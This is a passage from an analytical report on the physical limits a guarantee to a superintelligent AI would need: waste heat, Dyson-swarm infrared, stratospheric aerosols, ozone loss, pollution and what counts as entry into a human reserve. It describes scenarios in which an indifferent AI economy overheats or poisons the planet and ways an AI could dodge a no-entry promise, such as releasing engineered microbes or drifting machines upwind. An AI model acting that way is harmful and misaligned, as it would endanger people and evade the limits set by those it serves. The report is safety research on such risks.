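where T₀ is the starting temperature (288 kelvin for the Earth), A the share of sunlight reflected and S the 1,360 W/m² that arrives from the Sun. For small amounts of heat this works out at 0.3 °C for each watt per square metre, less than half of the 0.76 °C that the IPCC's figures imply. The formula leaves out the feedbacks from water vapour and clouds, and Balbi and Lingam accept that it underestimates the warming.

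"Waste Heat and Habitability" uses two temperature thresholds. At 6 °C of warming, models of how species depend on one another suggest a global collapse of biodiversity. At about 42 °C, the upper air becomes so moist that the planet starts to lose its water to space. In the paper's model, energy use that grows by 1% a year ends habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years, and solar power hardly delays this. Because the growth is exponential, large errors in the heat estimate change the date relatively little. If machines released only a tenth as much heat as the model assumes, habitable conditions would end about 230 years later.

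The next table gives the number of years from today to each point. These are original calculations, using the IPCC's conversion for the first row and the inverse of Balbi and Lingam's formula for the other two.

| Waste heat | Multiple of today's energy use | 1% growth a year | 2% growth a year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 W/m² (3 °C) | 100 | 460 | 230 | 13 | 7 |
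| 20 W/m² (6 °C without feedbacks) | 520 | 630 | 320 | 18 | 9 |
| 172 W/m² (42 °C without feedbacks) | 4,400 | 840 | 420 | 24 | 12 |

With feedbacks, the warming would pass 6 °C at about 200 times today's energy use. The last row is also too generous. In simple models, a planet whose air is saturated with water vapour can radiate only 280 to 300 W/m² to space, however hot its surface gets. The Earth already absorbs 240 W/m², so an extra 40 to 60 W/m² of steady heat might be enough to start a runaway. Energy use would reach that level after ten or eleven doublings.

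A surplus of 60 W/m² would take thousands of years to boil away the oceans, but nobody would survive that long. It could warm the top 100 metres of the sea by 10 °C in about two years. The ocean delays today's warming by decades, but it would give little protection against so much heat.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, set the limit much higher, at a surface temperature of 100 °C. Their formula puts that point more than 300 years away at 3% growth and between 60 and 70 years away at 15%, the recent pace for data centres. This applies the growth rate of a small sector to the whole world's energy use. They do give a reason, which is that AI's electricity demand should equal everyone else's by about 2050, but starting from their 1.5% share, the date is nearer 2060 if other demand grows by 3% a year. The 1.5% also seems to cover all data centres, and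 Forethought estimates that AI accounts for only 10–20% of their power. (Smith works at Blue Origin, one of the companies that want to put data centres in orbit.)

### How fast an automated economy could get there

At past growth rates, the heat limit is centuries away. A superintelligent AI could bring it close, because the number of workers now limits physical production, and machines that build more machines need no workers. By three estimates, such an economy would double in about a year or less.

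Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that Davidson and Hadshar call rough, estimates in two ways that robots and factories could double in about a year. The first starts from US factories, which each year produce goods worth roughly half the value of their buildings and equipment. At that rate they could copy themselves in about two years, and AI managers might make this two to four times faster. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night, and is twice as productive as an average worker. It would earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it to about one.

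Those figures assume today's physical technology. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to rise from there, doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot population. Their upper bound on the growth rate is a doubling in days or weeks, based on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. It replaces the human workers with robots and chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. The system doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. The doubling time is 20 months if only half of the output is reinvested, and nearly two years without fossil fuels. The calculation holds technology at its 2017 level,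 which makes the estimate conservative, but it ignores the rising cost of ores as the best deposits run out.

The independent researcher Carl Shulman expects doublings within months. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he points out that an AI chip costs about $30,000, which a skilled worker on $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. If one chip could do that worker's job, it would soon pay for its replacement. The best solar panels already take less than a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and Shulman thinks better technology could cut the doubling time for energy to about a month.

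All three figures are ceilings for an economy that puts most of its output into growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series on the subject, acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and a forum user who reposted the interview objected that the analysis shows such growth is possible but does very little to show how likely it is. That objection is fair for the next decade or two of human industry. But a territorial guarantee presupposes an AI that can do all human work, so the main uncertainty is whether that AI would want to reinvest nearly everything, and whether it would do so on Earth.

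Even then, the seven years in the table are counted from too early a date, because the machine economy would begin small. In Binder's model of the build-out, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. If total energy use followed the same path and then doubled yearly, it would reach a hundred times today's level after about 11 years, or 15 if the later doublings took two years each.

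Shulman regards heat as the limit on such growth on Earth. He imagines an energy budget of a million watts per person, which for 8 billion people is about 16 W/m². Solar panels on dark surfaces might supply it with only modest extra heat. Reactors could also supply it, but their heat would add four times the forcing of doubled carbon dioxide, and with enough of them "eventually the oceans would boil". He would rather move computing off the planet, at a cost a wealthy society could bear.

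People would have strong reason to stop well short of that, but machines would not, because chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person and warmer air only makes them somewhat more expensive to cool. The Spectator summarises a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book in which fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the planet is too hot for anything but machines. The hourly copying is far beyond any of the estimates above. The AI's indifference is more plausible, because it could let the heat build up without being hostile to humans.

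### The claim of a 6.5-year deadline

Zhu and Zhu's second paper gives a much shorter timeline, warning that heat from human activity will breach critical thresholds in less than 6.5 years. It proposes adding AI's heat as a tenth "planetary boundary" to a well-known list of nine environmental limits.

The world is about 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming. Zhu and Zhu take the climate's heat capacity to be 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, so warming it by another 0.3 °C would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth absorbs 1.36 W/m² more than it emits, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, and at that rate it would reach 1.5 °C in 6.5 years.

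That yearly gain is almost entirely greenhouse warming. It is mostly energy from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep the planet from shedding, though Zhu and Zhu call it "un-emitted waste heat". Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* reports that the ten-year average of the imbalance reached a record in 2025. Human activity is the cause, through emissions rather than heat from machines. The energy humanity uses in a year equals 3% of the gain, and the energy data centres use equals less than 0.01%.

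The paper acknowledges that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor" and leaves AI out of the 6.5-year calculation. In the paper's worst case, AI shortens the deadline to four or five years. To do that, AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW throughout the period, 10 to 20 times humanity's current total energy use.

The deadline is doubtful even as a forecast of global warming. It implies warming of almost half a degree per decade, but the recent rate is about a quarter of a degree, partly because much of the heat sinks into the deep ocean. The 1.5 °C mark is also a political target. The risks keep increasing above it, but no single collapse is known to begin there. The first paper gives no number for its limit.

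Waste heat would still be harmful at a larger scale, and Balbi and Lingam's limit still applies. But a guarantee based on the 6.5-year figure would attribute to the AI warming that human emissions caused. In the near term, AI warms the climate mainly through the carbon dioxide from its power plants.

### Heat from a swarm beyond the Earth's orbit

Computers in space barely warm the Earth as long as they are few. The million data-centre satellites that SpaceX and others have proposed would give off about 120 billion watts of heat in total, and even if all of it reached the Earth, it would add only 0.0002 W/m². A Dyson swarm could have a much larger effect.

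A swarm outside the Earth's orbit does not block sunlight from reaching the Earth, but it radiates some of its heat inward as infrared. The Earth then receives heat from the whole sky, day and night, in addition to sunlight.

In a steady state, a complete shell around the Sun has to radiate the Sun's whole output from its outer surface. At a radius of r astronomical units, that is 1,361/r² watts per square metre. The inner side of a thin shell is about as hot as the outer side, so the space inside fills with infrared of the same strength. Each square metre of the Earth's surface would receive 1,361/r² watts of this infrared, on top of the 240 watts it absorbs from the Sun on average.

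| Distance of the shell from the Sun | Extra heat on the Earth | Warming without feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 AU | 945 W/m² | 141 °C |
| 2.13 AU | 300 W/m² | 65 °C |
| 5 AU (near Jupiter's orbit) | 54 W/m² | 15 °C |
| 10 AU (near Saturn's orbit) | 14 W/m² | 4 °C |
| 30 AU (Neptune's orbit) | 1.5 W/m² | 0.5 °C |

With climate feedbacks, even the shell at Neptune's distance would warm the Earth by about 1 °C, and it would need 900 times the area of a shell at the Earth's distance. Special coatings don't help a closed shell, because infrared that the inner wall reflects stays inside until something absorbs it, and so builds up to the same intensity as it would without the coating.

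Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied a swarm of solar panels around the Sun. Solar panels work badly when hot, and those inside the Earth's orbit either overheat or take too much of the Earth's light. A large complete sphere outside it would run efficiently but raise the Earth's temperature by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

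As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 AU that would cover 22% of the sky and turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity. He calculates that it would warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. Gaps in the sphere would let infrared escape, and a black coating on the outside would help the panels radiate most of their heat away from the Sun. The structure would take 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

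The 3 °C estimate is probably too low. Peters told pv magazine that the relevant questions come down to the conservation of energy, so his model appears to leave out climate feedbacks. Without feedbacks, 3 °C of warming corresponds to about 10 W/m², which the IPCC's conversion would turn into 7 or 8 °C, though that conversion is already unreliable at that size. The electricity also ends up as heat. If the AI used it for computing on the panels, they would run hotter, and more infrared would reach the Earth.

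Nobody could shield a regional reserve from this heat, because it would come from the whole sky. The spectrum clause that protects sunlight would not cover this heat if it stopped at the near infrared, since panels at 2.13 AU glow at much longer wavelengths. A guarantee has to limit the total heat arriving from space, including the thermal infrared.

### What a regional reserve would feel

On the ground, heat can reach a reserve from a single installation next to the border or from the combined industry of the rest of the planet. Cities show that local heat can matter, as they are typically 4 to 6 °C warmer than the surrounding countryside, according to a Business Today (2026) report on a study of data centres. Most of the difference comes from dark, dry surfaces, and heat from engines and buildings adds to it.

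The study used satellite readings from before and after data centres opened. It reported that land surfaces around them warmed by 2.07 °C on average and by up to 9.1 °C, and that 1 °C of warming was still measurable 4.5 km away. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers estimated that the warming reaches about 10 km and could affect 343 million people. The study had not yet been peer reviewed.

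The blogger Andy Masley points out that the satellites behind these figures measured how hot the ground and roofs would feel to the touch. The figures probably don't describe air warmed by computers, so they aren't strong evidence that waste heat crosses borders. A roof or a car park can be 20 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day, so new buildings that cover a tenth of a satellite pixel would raise its average by 2 °C without warming the field next door.

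Masley also calculates that if a large data centre of 100 megawatts put all its heat into the ground within 1.6 km, the ground would receive 12.5 W/m². A surface in a light breeze loses at least 10 to 15 W/m² for each degree that it warms, so even this impossible case would cause less than the 1.5 °C of warming that the study found at that distance. Since most of the heat rises and blows away, Masley puts the real effect at 0.02 to 0.05 °C. He admits that he cannot explain why the temperature jumps when the centres open and not during construction, but his argument about the power does not depend on that, and today's data centres can be ruled out as a cause of regional warming.

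An AI's installations could be ten thousand times larger. An industrial zone 100 km long and 100 km wide that released 1 TW, a twentieth of humanity's energy use, would give off 100 W/m². Wind that crossed it at 5 metres per second and mixed the heat through the lowest kilometre of air would be about 1.7 °C warmer at the far side. Most of that warming would reach a reserve just downwind on many days of the year, and it would decrease with distance as the warm air mixed upward. Rivers would also carry heat into reserves. If the AI cooled its machines with a river the size of the Rhine at Cologne, every 10 GW of heat would warm the water by about 1.2 °C.

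Farther away, the heat becomes part of the global average. A mass of warm air takes roughly one to three months to radiate its extra heat to space, and in that time the prevailing winds could carry it around the world. Balbi and Lingam cite climate simulations by Mark Flanner in which waste heat of about 1.2 W/m² over the United States and western Europe in 2100 warms the two regions by 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The same heat per square metre over the entire globe would eventually cause about 0.9 °C of warming. Winds carry some of the heat from the places that release it to places that don't, which would include a reserve without industry.

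Protecting a regional reserve therefore takes two limits. A buffer zone along the border, and along the rivers that flow in, would deal with hot winds and water. Only a cap on the AI's heat over the whole planet would deal with the rest of the warming. A cap of 0.1 W/m² would let the AI release about 50 TW, two and a half times what humanity uses today, and would eventually warm the planet by less than 0.1 °C. The cap would be better set in watts than in degrees, because warming would lag too far behind the heat released by an economy that doubles every year. Starting from today's level, such an economy would release about 0.6 W/m² after four years, while the ocean would still be delaying most of the warming. Three years later, it would release eight times as much heat.

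## Changes to the shared atmosphere

When machines stop releasing heat, the air loses the added heat within a few months. But many gases stay in the air for decades or centuries, and the wind spreads them over the whole planet long before they disappear.

### Why air cannot be divided

Strong westerly winds can carry smoke around the world in two or three weeks. Holzer (1999) modeled trace gases in the atmosphere and found that a gas released in one place spreads evenly around its band of latitude in about three months. Exchange between the hemispheres takes longer. Holzer puts it at about seven months, while Bowman and Cohen (1997) calculate that air mixes within the tropics in about four months and consider this compatible with an exchange time of a year. Bowman and Erukhimova (2004) divide the lower atmosphere into the tropics and the regions north and south of them. Air spreads quickly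 within each zone and more slowly between them.

The stratosphere, which lies about 15 to 50 km up and holds most of the ozone, has its own, slower circulation. Air enters it above the tropics, drifts towards the poles over one to several years, and sinks there in winter. Rain does not remove particles from this layer, so fine ones stay in it for a year or more, compared with about a week near the ground.

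Whether a substance respects distance depends on how its lifetime compares with these mixing times.

| Substance | Typical time in the air | How far it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Soot, dust and sulphate near the ground | About a week | Across a continent or an ocean |
| Water vapour | 8–10 days | A few thousand kilometres |
| Mercury vapour | Several months to a year | Most of the planet |
| Sulphate in the stratosphere | 1–2 years | One or both hemispheres |
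| Methane | About 12 years | The planet |
| Ozone-destroying CFC gases | About 50–100 years | The planet |
| Carbon dioxide | A fifth or so remains after 1,000 years | The planet |

A substance that lasts a week in the air can reach a regional reserve only from upwind, so a buffer zone protects against it. One that lasts several years spreads to nearly the same concentration everywhere, so where the AI releases it makes almost no difference to the reserve. A limit on such a substance has to cover all the AI's emissions of it, however small the reserve is.

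If the reserve is the whole planet, a ban on entry keeps the AI's factories off it. The remaining pollution comes from above, in the form of rocket exhaust, satellites that burn up as they fall, or material that the AI drops on purpose.

### Greenhouse gases

*Geoengineering* (Lazard, Bissett and Dyke 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, puts the average concentration of carbon dioxide in the air in 2024 at more than 422 parts per million (ppm) and takes 350 ppm as the safe level. By the IPCC's figures, every further 10 ppm adds about 0.13 W/m² of heating and eventually about 0.1 °C of warming. The paper cites an estimate that each degree of warming shrinks the world economy by 12%, far more than most earlier estimates. The climate would become dangerous long before the air became harmful to breathe, since a common workplace limit for carbon dioxide is 5,000 ppm over an eight-hour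 day.

If the 0.1 W/m² cap proposed for the AI's waste heat were also applied to carbon dioxide, the AI could raise the atmospheric concentration by about 7.5 ppm, roughly three years of the current rise from human emissions. The cap has to apply only to the AI's own contribution, because otherwise human emissions alone could breach the guarantee.

An AI could warm the planet without burning any fuel. Chip factories use fluorinated gases to etch silicon and clean equipment, and some of these trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By an original calculation from the gases' standard warming strengths, adding 1 W/m² of forcing would take about 46 million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride, one of these gases, or roughly 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Sulphur hexafluoride also lasts for about a thousand years or longer, so a factory could do lasting damage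 with leaks far smaller by weight than a power plant's emissions. A limit on carbon dioxide alone would not cover these leaks.

Too little carbon dioxide is also dangerous. The air holds about 900 billion tonnes of carbon, which an AI could extract and use as a building material. Wheat, rice and most other crops stop growing at around 150 ppm, and a fall to that level would cool the Earth by about 4.5 °C. The oceans would slow the fall by releasing some of their carbon. The guarantee therefore needs a lower limit on carbon dioxide as well as an upper one.

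### Reflective particles in the stratosphere

In June 1991 the volcano Pinatubo, in the Philippines, threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas turned into fine droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect sunlight. Within a year they had spread over both hemispheres, and the Earth's surface was about 0.5 °C cooler. The droplets settled out over the next two or three years, and temperatures recovered.

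Stratospheric aerosol injection would do the same deliberately, with aircraft or balloons that release sulphur dioxide or another reflective material every year. In climate models, each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year cools the planet by about 0.1 °C. An AI could use it, as it could use a sunshade, to offset the warming from its waste heat. Cancelling the 3 °C of warming from a hundredfold rise in energy use would take about 30 million tonnes a year, roughly twice what Pinatubo released. The real amount would probably be greater, because at high doses the droplets grow, and large droplets reflect less light and fall sooner.

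The reserve would then have the right temperature, but its sky would be hazier and its sunlight weaker. After Pinatubo erupted in 1991, total sunlight at the ground fell by about 2.5%. Direct sunlight fell by around a fifth, but most of that light still reached the ground after sulfate droplets scattered it, which whitened the sky. Plants can use scattered light well, yet the overall loss of sunlight still seems to have lowered maize yields by an estimated 9%. Rainfall over land also dropped in 1992 and rivers carried less water, because weaker sunlight evaporates less water from the sea.

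The effects are uneven because the tropical rain belt moves towards the warmer hemisphere. Particles over the Northern Hemisphere cool it and push the belt south, away from the Sahel, the dry strip of Africa south of the Sahara. Three of the four driest Sahel summers between 1900 and 2010 followed large volcanic eruptions in the Northern Hemisphere. Sulphur from European and North American industry probably contributed to the Sahel's long drought between the late 1960s and the 1980s, when rainfall was about a quarter or more below its 1950s level. Famine there killed roughly 100,000 people in the early 1970s.

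Cooling one region can harm another. Suppose a northern country outside the reserve asks the AI for cooler summers. The AI releases particles over the north and the heatwaves ease, but the tropical rain belt shifts and harvests fail in an African reserve that the AI never approached. The global average temperature hardly changes, and temperatures in the reserve may be pleasant that year, so only a clause on rainfall would cover the harm. Releasing equal amounts north and south of the equator, as recent model experiments do, reduces the shift of the rain belt. Other changes remain, partly because the particles warm the stratosphere.

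*Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects* (2026) compares five models in which aerosol injection cancels all surface warming after 2025, under moderate greenhouse emissions. All five show less ozone worldwide in the first three decades. Unlike earlier comparisons, this one uses the same particles in every model. Disagreement among the earlier models had made it hard to tell a real effect from a software artifact.

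Particles fall out within a year or two, so the cooling lasts only as long as somebody keeps adding them. A sudden stop brings back the warming the particles had hidden, an effect known as termination shock. In model simulations, the warming over land is well outside anything in the twentieth century, and almost half the land becomes drier even though global rainfall increases. *What is termination shock*, an explainer from SRM360, a nonprofit that covers these methods, reports an estimate that species would have to migrate almost three times as fast as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable climate. Food production would also suffer in many regions.

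SRM360's *Termination shock*, a graphic based on simulations from 2024, shows that restarting within a few months would avoid the rapid warming that follows a longer interruption. People could insure themselves by keeping their own aircraft and sulphur ready, at least while the amounts were small enough for human industry to supply. At 30 million tonnes a year, that would be a very large programme. It would also leave the AI's heat in place, so the people of the reserve would be running the machinery that hides the AI's breach. Once the masking is large, ordering the AI to stop immediately is the wrong remedy. A guarantee would have to require the AI to remove the heat first and then taper off the particles.

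### Ozone loss

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the Sun's UV-B, the ultraviolet light that burns skin and damages crops. Each 1% loss of ozone makes the light that reaches the ground a little over 1% more effective at causing sunburn. A lasting 10% loss worldwide would cause about 300,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, have caused most of the ozone loss so far. They are harmless near the ground but survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Northern countries released most of the gas, but the worst damage came over Antarctica, because clouds that form there in the extreme winter cold speed up the reactions. More than half the ozone above the continent still disappears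 in a typical spring.

Scientists first warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed in a 1987 treaty to phase them out. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state some decades from now. That is a success by human standards, but an industry that doubled every year would grow about 8,000-fold in the thirteen years between the warning and the treaty.

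*A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026), which concerns aerosol injection, proposes that particles should not react with the gases of the stratosphere and that any change they cause in ozone should be small compared with its natural variability. A guarantee could use the same threshold. It works for the global average, which varies by roughly 1% from year to year. Over a single country, ozone can swing by tens of percent within a week, so a regional reserve that compared the AI's effect with those swings would allow far too much. Even a local clause should use an average over several years.

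### Pollution that machines do not mind

Factories that run without people can operate in air that would make people ill. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots become the main producers and consumers, and cover farmland with solar panels because agriculture pays less. Toxic pollution also rises in some regions, without affecting the machines. Most people starve or die of other side effects of the machine economy, although nobody intended to kill them. The scenario includes no specific pollutants or concentrations, so it gives a reason why pollution might go unchecked but little indication of how fast the air would become dangerous.

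*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues more generally that most possible changes to the Earth would be fatal to humans. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and narrow ranges of temperature and pressure, while machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. An AI that changed the planet on a large scale without regard for humans would therefore probably cross one of these limits. The paper compares this to generating a planet at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But an AI on Earth would start with a habitable planet, and most industry changes the air only slightly. The argument is stronger as a reason to write down many limits, since an AI could respect nine and still breach a tenth.

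A superintelligent AI would also have reason to avoid some kinds of air pollution, because they harm machines. Dust reduces the output of solar panels, acid gases corrode circuits, and chip factories need cleaner air than hospitals. But the AI could filter the air its factories use, and machines and people tolerate different levels of pollution.

The level at which fine particles harm people is well established. The World Health Organization recommends a yearly average below 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and every further 10 micrograms raises the death rate by about 8%. The industrial zone described earlier, 100 km across with a steady wind of 5 metres per second and a kilometre of mixed air, would add 5 micrograms per cubic metre at its far side if it released about 80,000 tonnes of fine dust a year. One large coal plant without filters could emit that much. Rain would remove most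 of the dust within a week or so, so a buffer zone would help, but the wind could carry dust about 3,000 km in a week.

Other poisons travel much further. Mercury from power plants and mines spreads through the air, settles in the sea and builds up in fish. Industrial chemicals called PCBs evaporate in warm places and condense in cold ones. In the 1980s, Inuit women in northern Quebec, far from any factory that used PCBs, had about five times as much of them in their breast milk as women in the south of the province. Even a remote reserve could therefore receive a lot of pollution from elsewhere. The parties could list the substances already known to be dangerous, but a superintelligent AI would invent new ones, so under its guarantee any new long-lived compound should count as harmful until tests show otherwise.

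### Oxygen and water vapour

Oxygen rusts metal and feeds fires, so a machine economy might be better off without it. The forum post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a hypothetical future in which automated companies compete to produce as much as possible and gradually use up resources that humans need but machines do not, such as atmospheric oxygen.

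Livina, Vaz Martins and Forbes (2015), in *Tipping point analysis of atmospheric oxygen concentration*, warn that a fall in atmospheric oxygen from 21% to 19% would cause significant health problems for humans and other animals. That seems overstated for healthy adults at sea level, who would get about as much oxygen as people now get at 800 metres. Altitude sickness usually begins at about 2,500 metres, equivalent to 15% or 16% oxygen at sea level. People who already live in high mountains or have lung disease would suffer from a smaller fall, and 19% would be a sensible threshold for a guarantee because it leaves a margin.

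By this report's calculation, lowering oxygen to 19% of the atmosphere would mean removing about 110 trillion tonnes of it. At the present rate of decline, which is mostly due to burning fuel, that would take four or five thousand years. An AI that tried to do it faster by burning fuel would need some 30 trillion tonnes of carbon, well above common estimates of all the coal, oil and gas in the ground. This could raise carbon dioxide to 14,000 ppm, and the resulting heat would kill people long before the loss of oxygen did.

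The AI could instead chill the air and draw off liquid oxygen, as industrial gas plants do. This would take about 125 times the energy that humanity uses in a year, and the liquid would more than fill the Caspian Sea. With a hundred times today's energy supply, the AI could finish in about fifteen months. It would have little reason to do so, because it could protect its machinery by filling its buildings with nitrogen, which would take a tiny fraction of the energy. Smelting metal from rock with electricity releases oxygen. The AI is therefore unlikely to remove the oxygen by accident and would gain little by doing it deliberately, so the clause against it would barely restrict the AI.

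Dry air would also suit machines, but the sea replaces the atmosphere's water every eight to ten days. Evaporation takes up about 40,000 TW, two thousand times humanity's energy use, so drying the whole planet with condensers is not feasible. Reducing evaporation is much easier. Solar panels on the sea add almost no heat, which makes them attractive under a cap on heat, but a covered sea evaporates less and the land downwind gets less rain. Evaporation from forests and fields also supplies rain, and land further west in Eurasia provides an estimated four fifths of China's water this way. If the AI paved the land upwind of a reserve, it could take much of the reserve's rain without diverting a river. Losing a quarter of the rain can bring famine, as it did in the Sahel.

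Lazard and colleagues report that China's Sky River project, a plan to increase rainfall over the country, has already raised concerns abroad about shared atmospheric resources. It is unclear how much rain cloud seeding adds, and a neighbour might blame it for an ordinary drought. The complaint would be more plausible against an AI with better methods.

### Pollution that starts in space

Satellites and rockets already pollute the air from above. Operators let old satellites in low orbits fall and burn up because dead ones left there can collide with working ones. About 1,590 tonnes of spacecraft fell back to the top of the atmosphere in 2024, including 360 tonnes of upper stages from SpaceX's Falcon rockets, according to *Optical and Radar Observations of the February 2025 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Re-entry* (2026).

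Metal from spacecraft that burn up on reentry remains in the atmosphere. Murphy, Abou-Ghanem and colleagues (2023), in *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles*, flew an instrument from Alaska that vaporised single particles with a laser and weighed their atoms. About 10% of the larger sulphuric acid droplets in the stratosphere contained aluminium and other metals from spacecraft. The evidence for the source is strong, because some particles held niobium and hafnium in the same ratio as an alloy used in rocket nozzles and lacked the extra sodium that meteors would have brought. Spacecraft already supplied about 210 tonnes of vaporised aluminium a year, compared with about 20 tonnes from meteors. Measurements from flights in 2017 showed no obvious difference between the hemispheres. Murphy and colleagues identified no definite harm, but they listed possible effects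 on clouds, droplet size and chemistry.

*Space waste* (Plaschke, 2025) reports that for 24 of the 43 elements studied, spacecraft put more into the upper atmosphere in 2024 than meteors did, up from 18 elements in 2015. Several of the 24 are metals that speed up chemical reactions, which is why ozone is a concern. *Measurement of a lithium plume from the uncontrolled re-entry* (Wing, Gerding and Plane, 2026) reports that about 20 hours after a Falcon 9 stage burned up, a laser instrument in Germany detected ten times the usual lithium at 96 km. A wind model traced the lithium back to the rocket's path west of Ireland.

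Rockets release exhaust into the atmosphere as they climb. Revell, Bannister and colleagues (2025), in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, modelled 2,040 launches a year in 2030, compared with 258 orbital launches in 2024. In the model, ozone outside the polar regions fell by 0.29%, about what the layer regains in a decade. Antarctic ozone fell by 3.9% in spring, although the margin of error includes no change. Of the 17 launch sites in the model, 16 were in the Northern Hemisphere, but their chlorine still reached Antarctica. Revell and colleagues conclude that launches from one site can have global impacts, which is why a regional reserve cannot protect its own ozone.

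Barker, Marais and colleagues (2026), in *Radiative Forcing and Ozone Depletion of a Decade of Satellite Megaconstellation Missions*, estimate a far smaller ozone loss of 0.02% by 2029, compared with 2% from the gases that governments already regulate. The amount and type of fuel probably explain most of the gap between the estimates. Solid fuel releases chlorine, while the kerosene rockets that launch most large satellite fleets release soot but no chlorine. Soot in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight, which warms the air there and slightly cools the ground. Barker and colleagues estimate a cooling effect of about 0.006 W/m², a six-hundredth the size of the warming effect from doubled carbon dioxide. They compare it to small, unplanned experiments in aerosol injection.

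Re-entry may damage the ozone layer more than either model shows. Eos' *Rocket Launches and Reentries Harm Earth's Ozone Layer* (2026) describes a study of the launches and re-entries of 2022 in which nitrogen oxides caused a significant part of the ozone loss. Revell and colleagues left out these gases, which form when falling objects heat the air. They found that alumina, the oxide left by burning aluminium, had little effect on its own at about 18,000 tonnes a year, but they cite a simulation in which 5 million tonnes a year destroyed 10% of the ozone.

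An AI's space industry could reach that scale. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so a fleet of a million would drop 200,000 a year. If each weighed two tonnes and half of that was aluminium, they would leave nearly 400,000 tonnes of alumina a year and, if ozone loss rises in proportion to alumina, destroy a little under 1% of the ozone. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) contrasts the 10,000 tonnes a year assumed in one re-entry model with Elon Musk's goal of 1 to 10 million. Ten million tonnes of satellites a year could produce about 9 million tonnes of alumina, enough to destroy well over 10% of the ozone. The alumina and ozone figures are this report's own rough estimates, and nobody has yet measured how fast chlorine reacts on such particles in real stratospheric conditions. *The Atmospheric Impacts of Re-entry and Launch (AIRL)* (2026), a white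 paper by an international group of scientists called the AIRL Working Group, says that the space industry is growing much faster than anyone can assess its effects and asks for €6–8 million for urgent research.

Safety rules can make this pollution worse. NASA requires the chance that a falling object injures someone to be below 1 in 10,000, and engineers meet such limits by designing satellites to burn up completely. *Space Sustainability* (2026) notes that such designs may leave more material in the air. A guarantee that forbade falling debris but ignored vapour would push an AI toward the same designs.

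### Whether a drifting molecule counts as entry

A ban on entry covers machines and agents. If it also covered every molecule that crossed the border, the AI would breach it on the first day. A single tonne of carbon dioxide, once mixed through the atmosphere, adds about three million molecules to every litre of air. A rule that no activity can satisfy gives people no protection, because careful and reckless AIs would both break it.

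If drifting objects did not count as entry, the AI could release an engineered virus upwind without breaking its promise to stay out. In 1981, wind carried foot-and-mouth virus from pigs in Brittany across the sea to cattle on the Isle of Wight, more than 200 km away. Dust-sized machines could travel the same way, and they should count as entry even if they have no engines.

The rules should distinguish things that can multiply or act after they arrive from passive ones. Smoke does harm in proportion to its amount, so a threshold works. One virus particle in the right animal can start an epidemic, so the parties can't set a safe amount. Microbes that the AI has designed or bred, and machines of any size, should therefore count as entry, with a threshold of zero. Everything passive belongs under the ban on effects, with a separate limit for each substance.

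| What crosses the border | Nothing that drifts counts | Every molecule counts | Only what can multiply or act counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide or smoke | Allowed | Breach | Covered by a limit on effects |
| Metal from a satellite that burned up elsewhere | Allowed | Breach | Covered by a limit on effects |
| An engineered microbe | Allowed | Breach | Breach |
| A dust-sized machine | Allowed | Breach | Breach |

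Courts have long had to decide whether drifting particles can trespass on land, and their rulings would influence how people read a clause defining entry. Some cases would be difficult under any wording. A ban on all microbes would be as unworkable as a ban on all molecules, because ordinary bacteria live on every surface, including an AI's machines, and desert dust carries live microbes across the Atlantic. Pollen from a crop that the AI had altered could permanently change wild plants inside the reserve. Because the altered genes can multiply there, the pollen should count as entry even if the AI planted the crop for human customers just outside the reserve.

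A satellite that burns up over the reserve is harder to classify because, if the reserve extends to 100 km, the satellite enters it intact but reaches the ground as dust. A planetary guarantee with that ceiling would forbid the usual way of disposing of satellites in low orbit, so the AI would have to send its old ones to higher orbits or away from the Earth. A regional guarantee would only move the re-entries elsewhere, and the same metals would reach the reserve through the stratosphere a year or two later.

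## Influence by information

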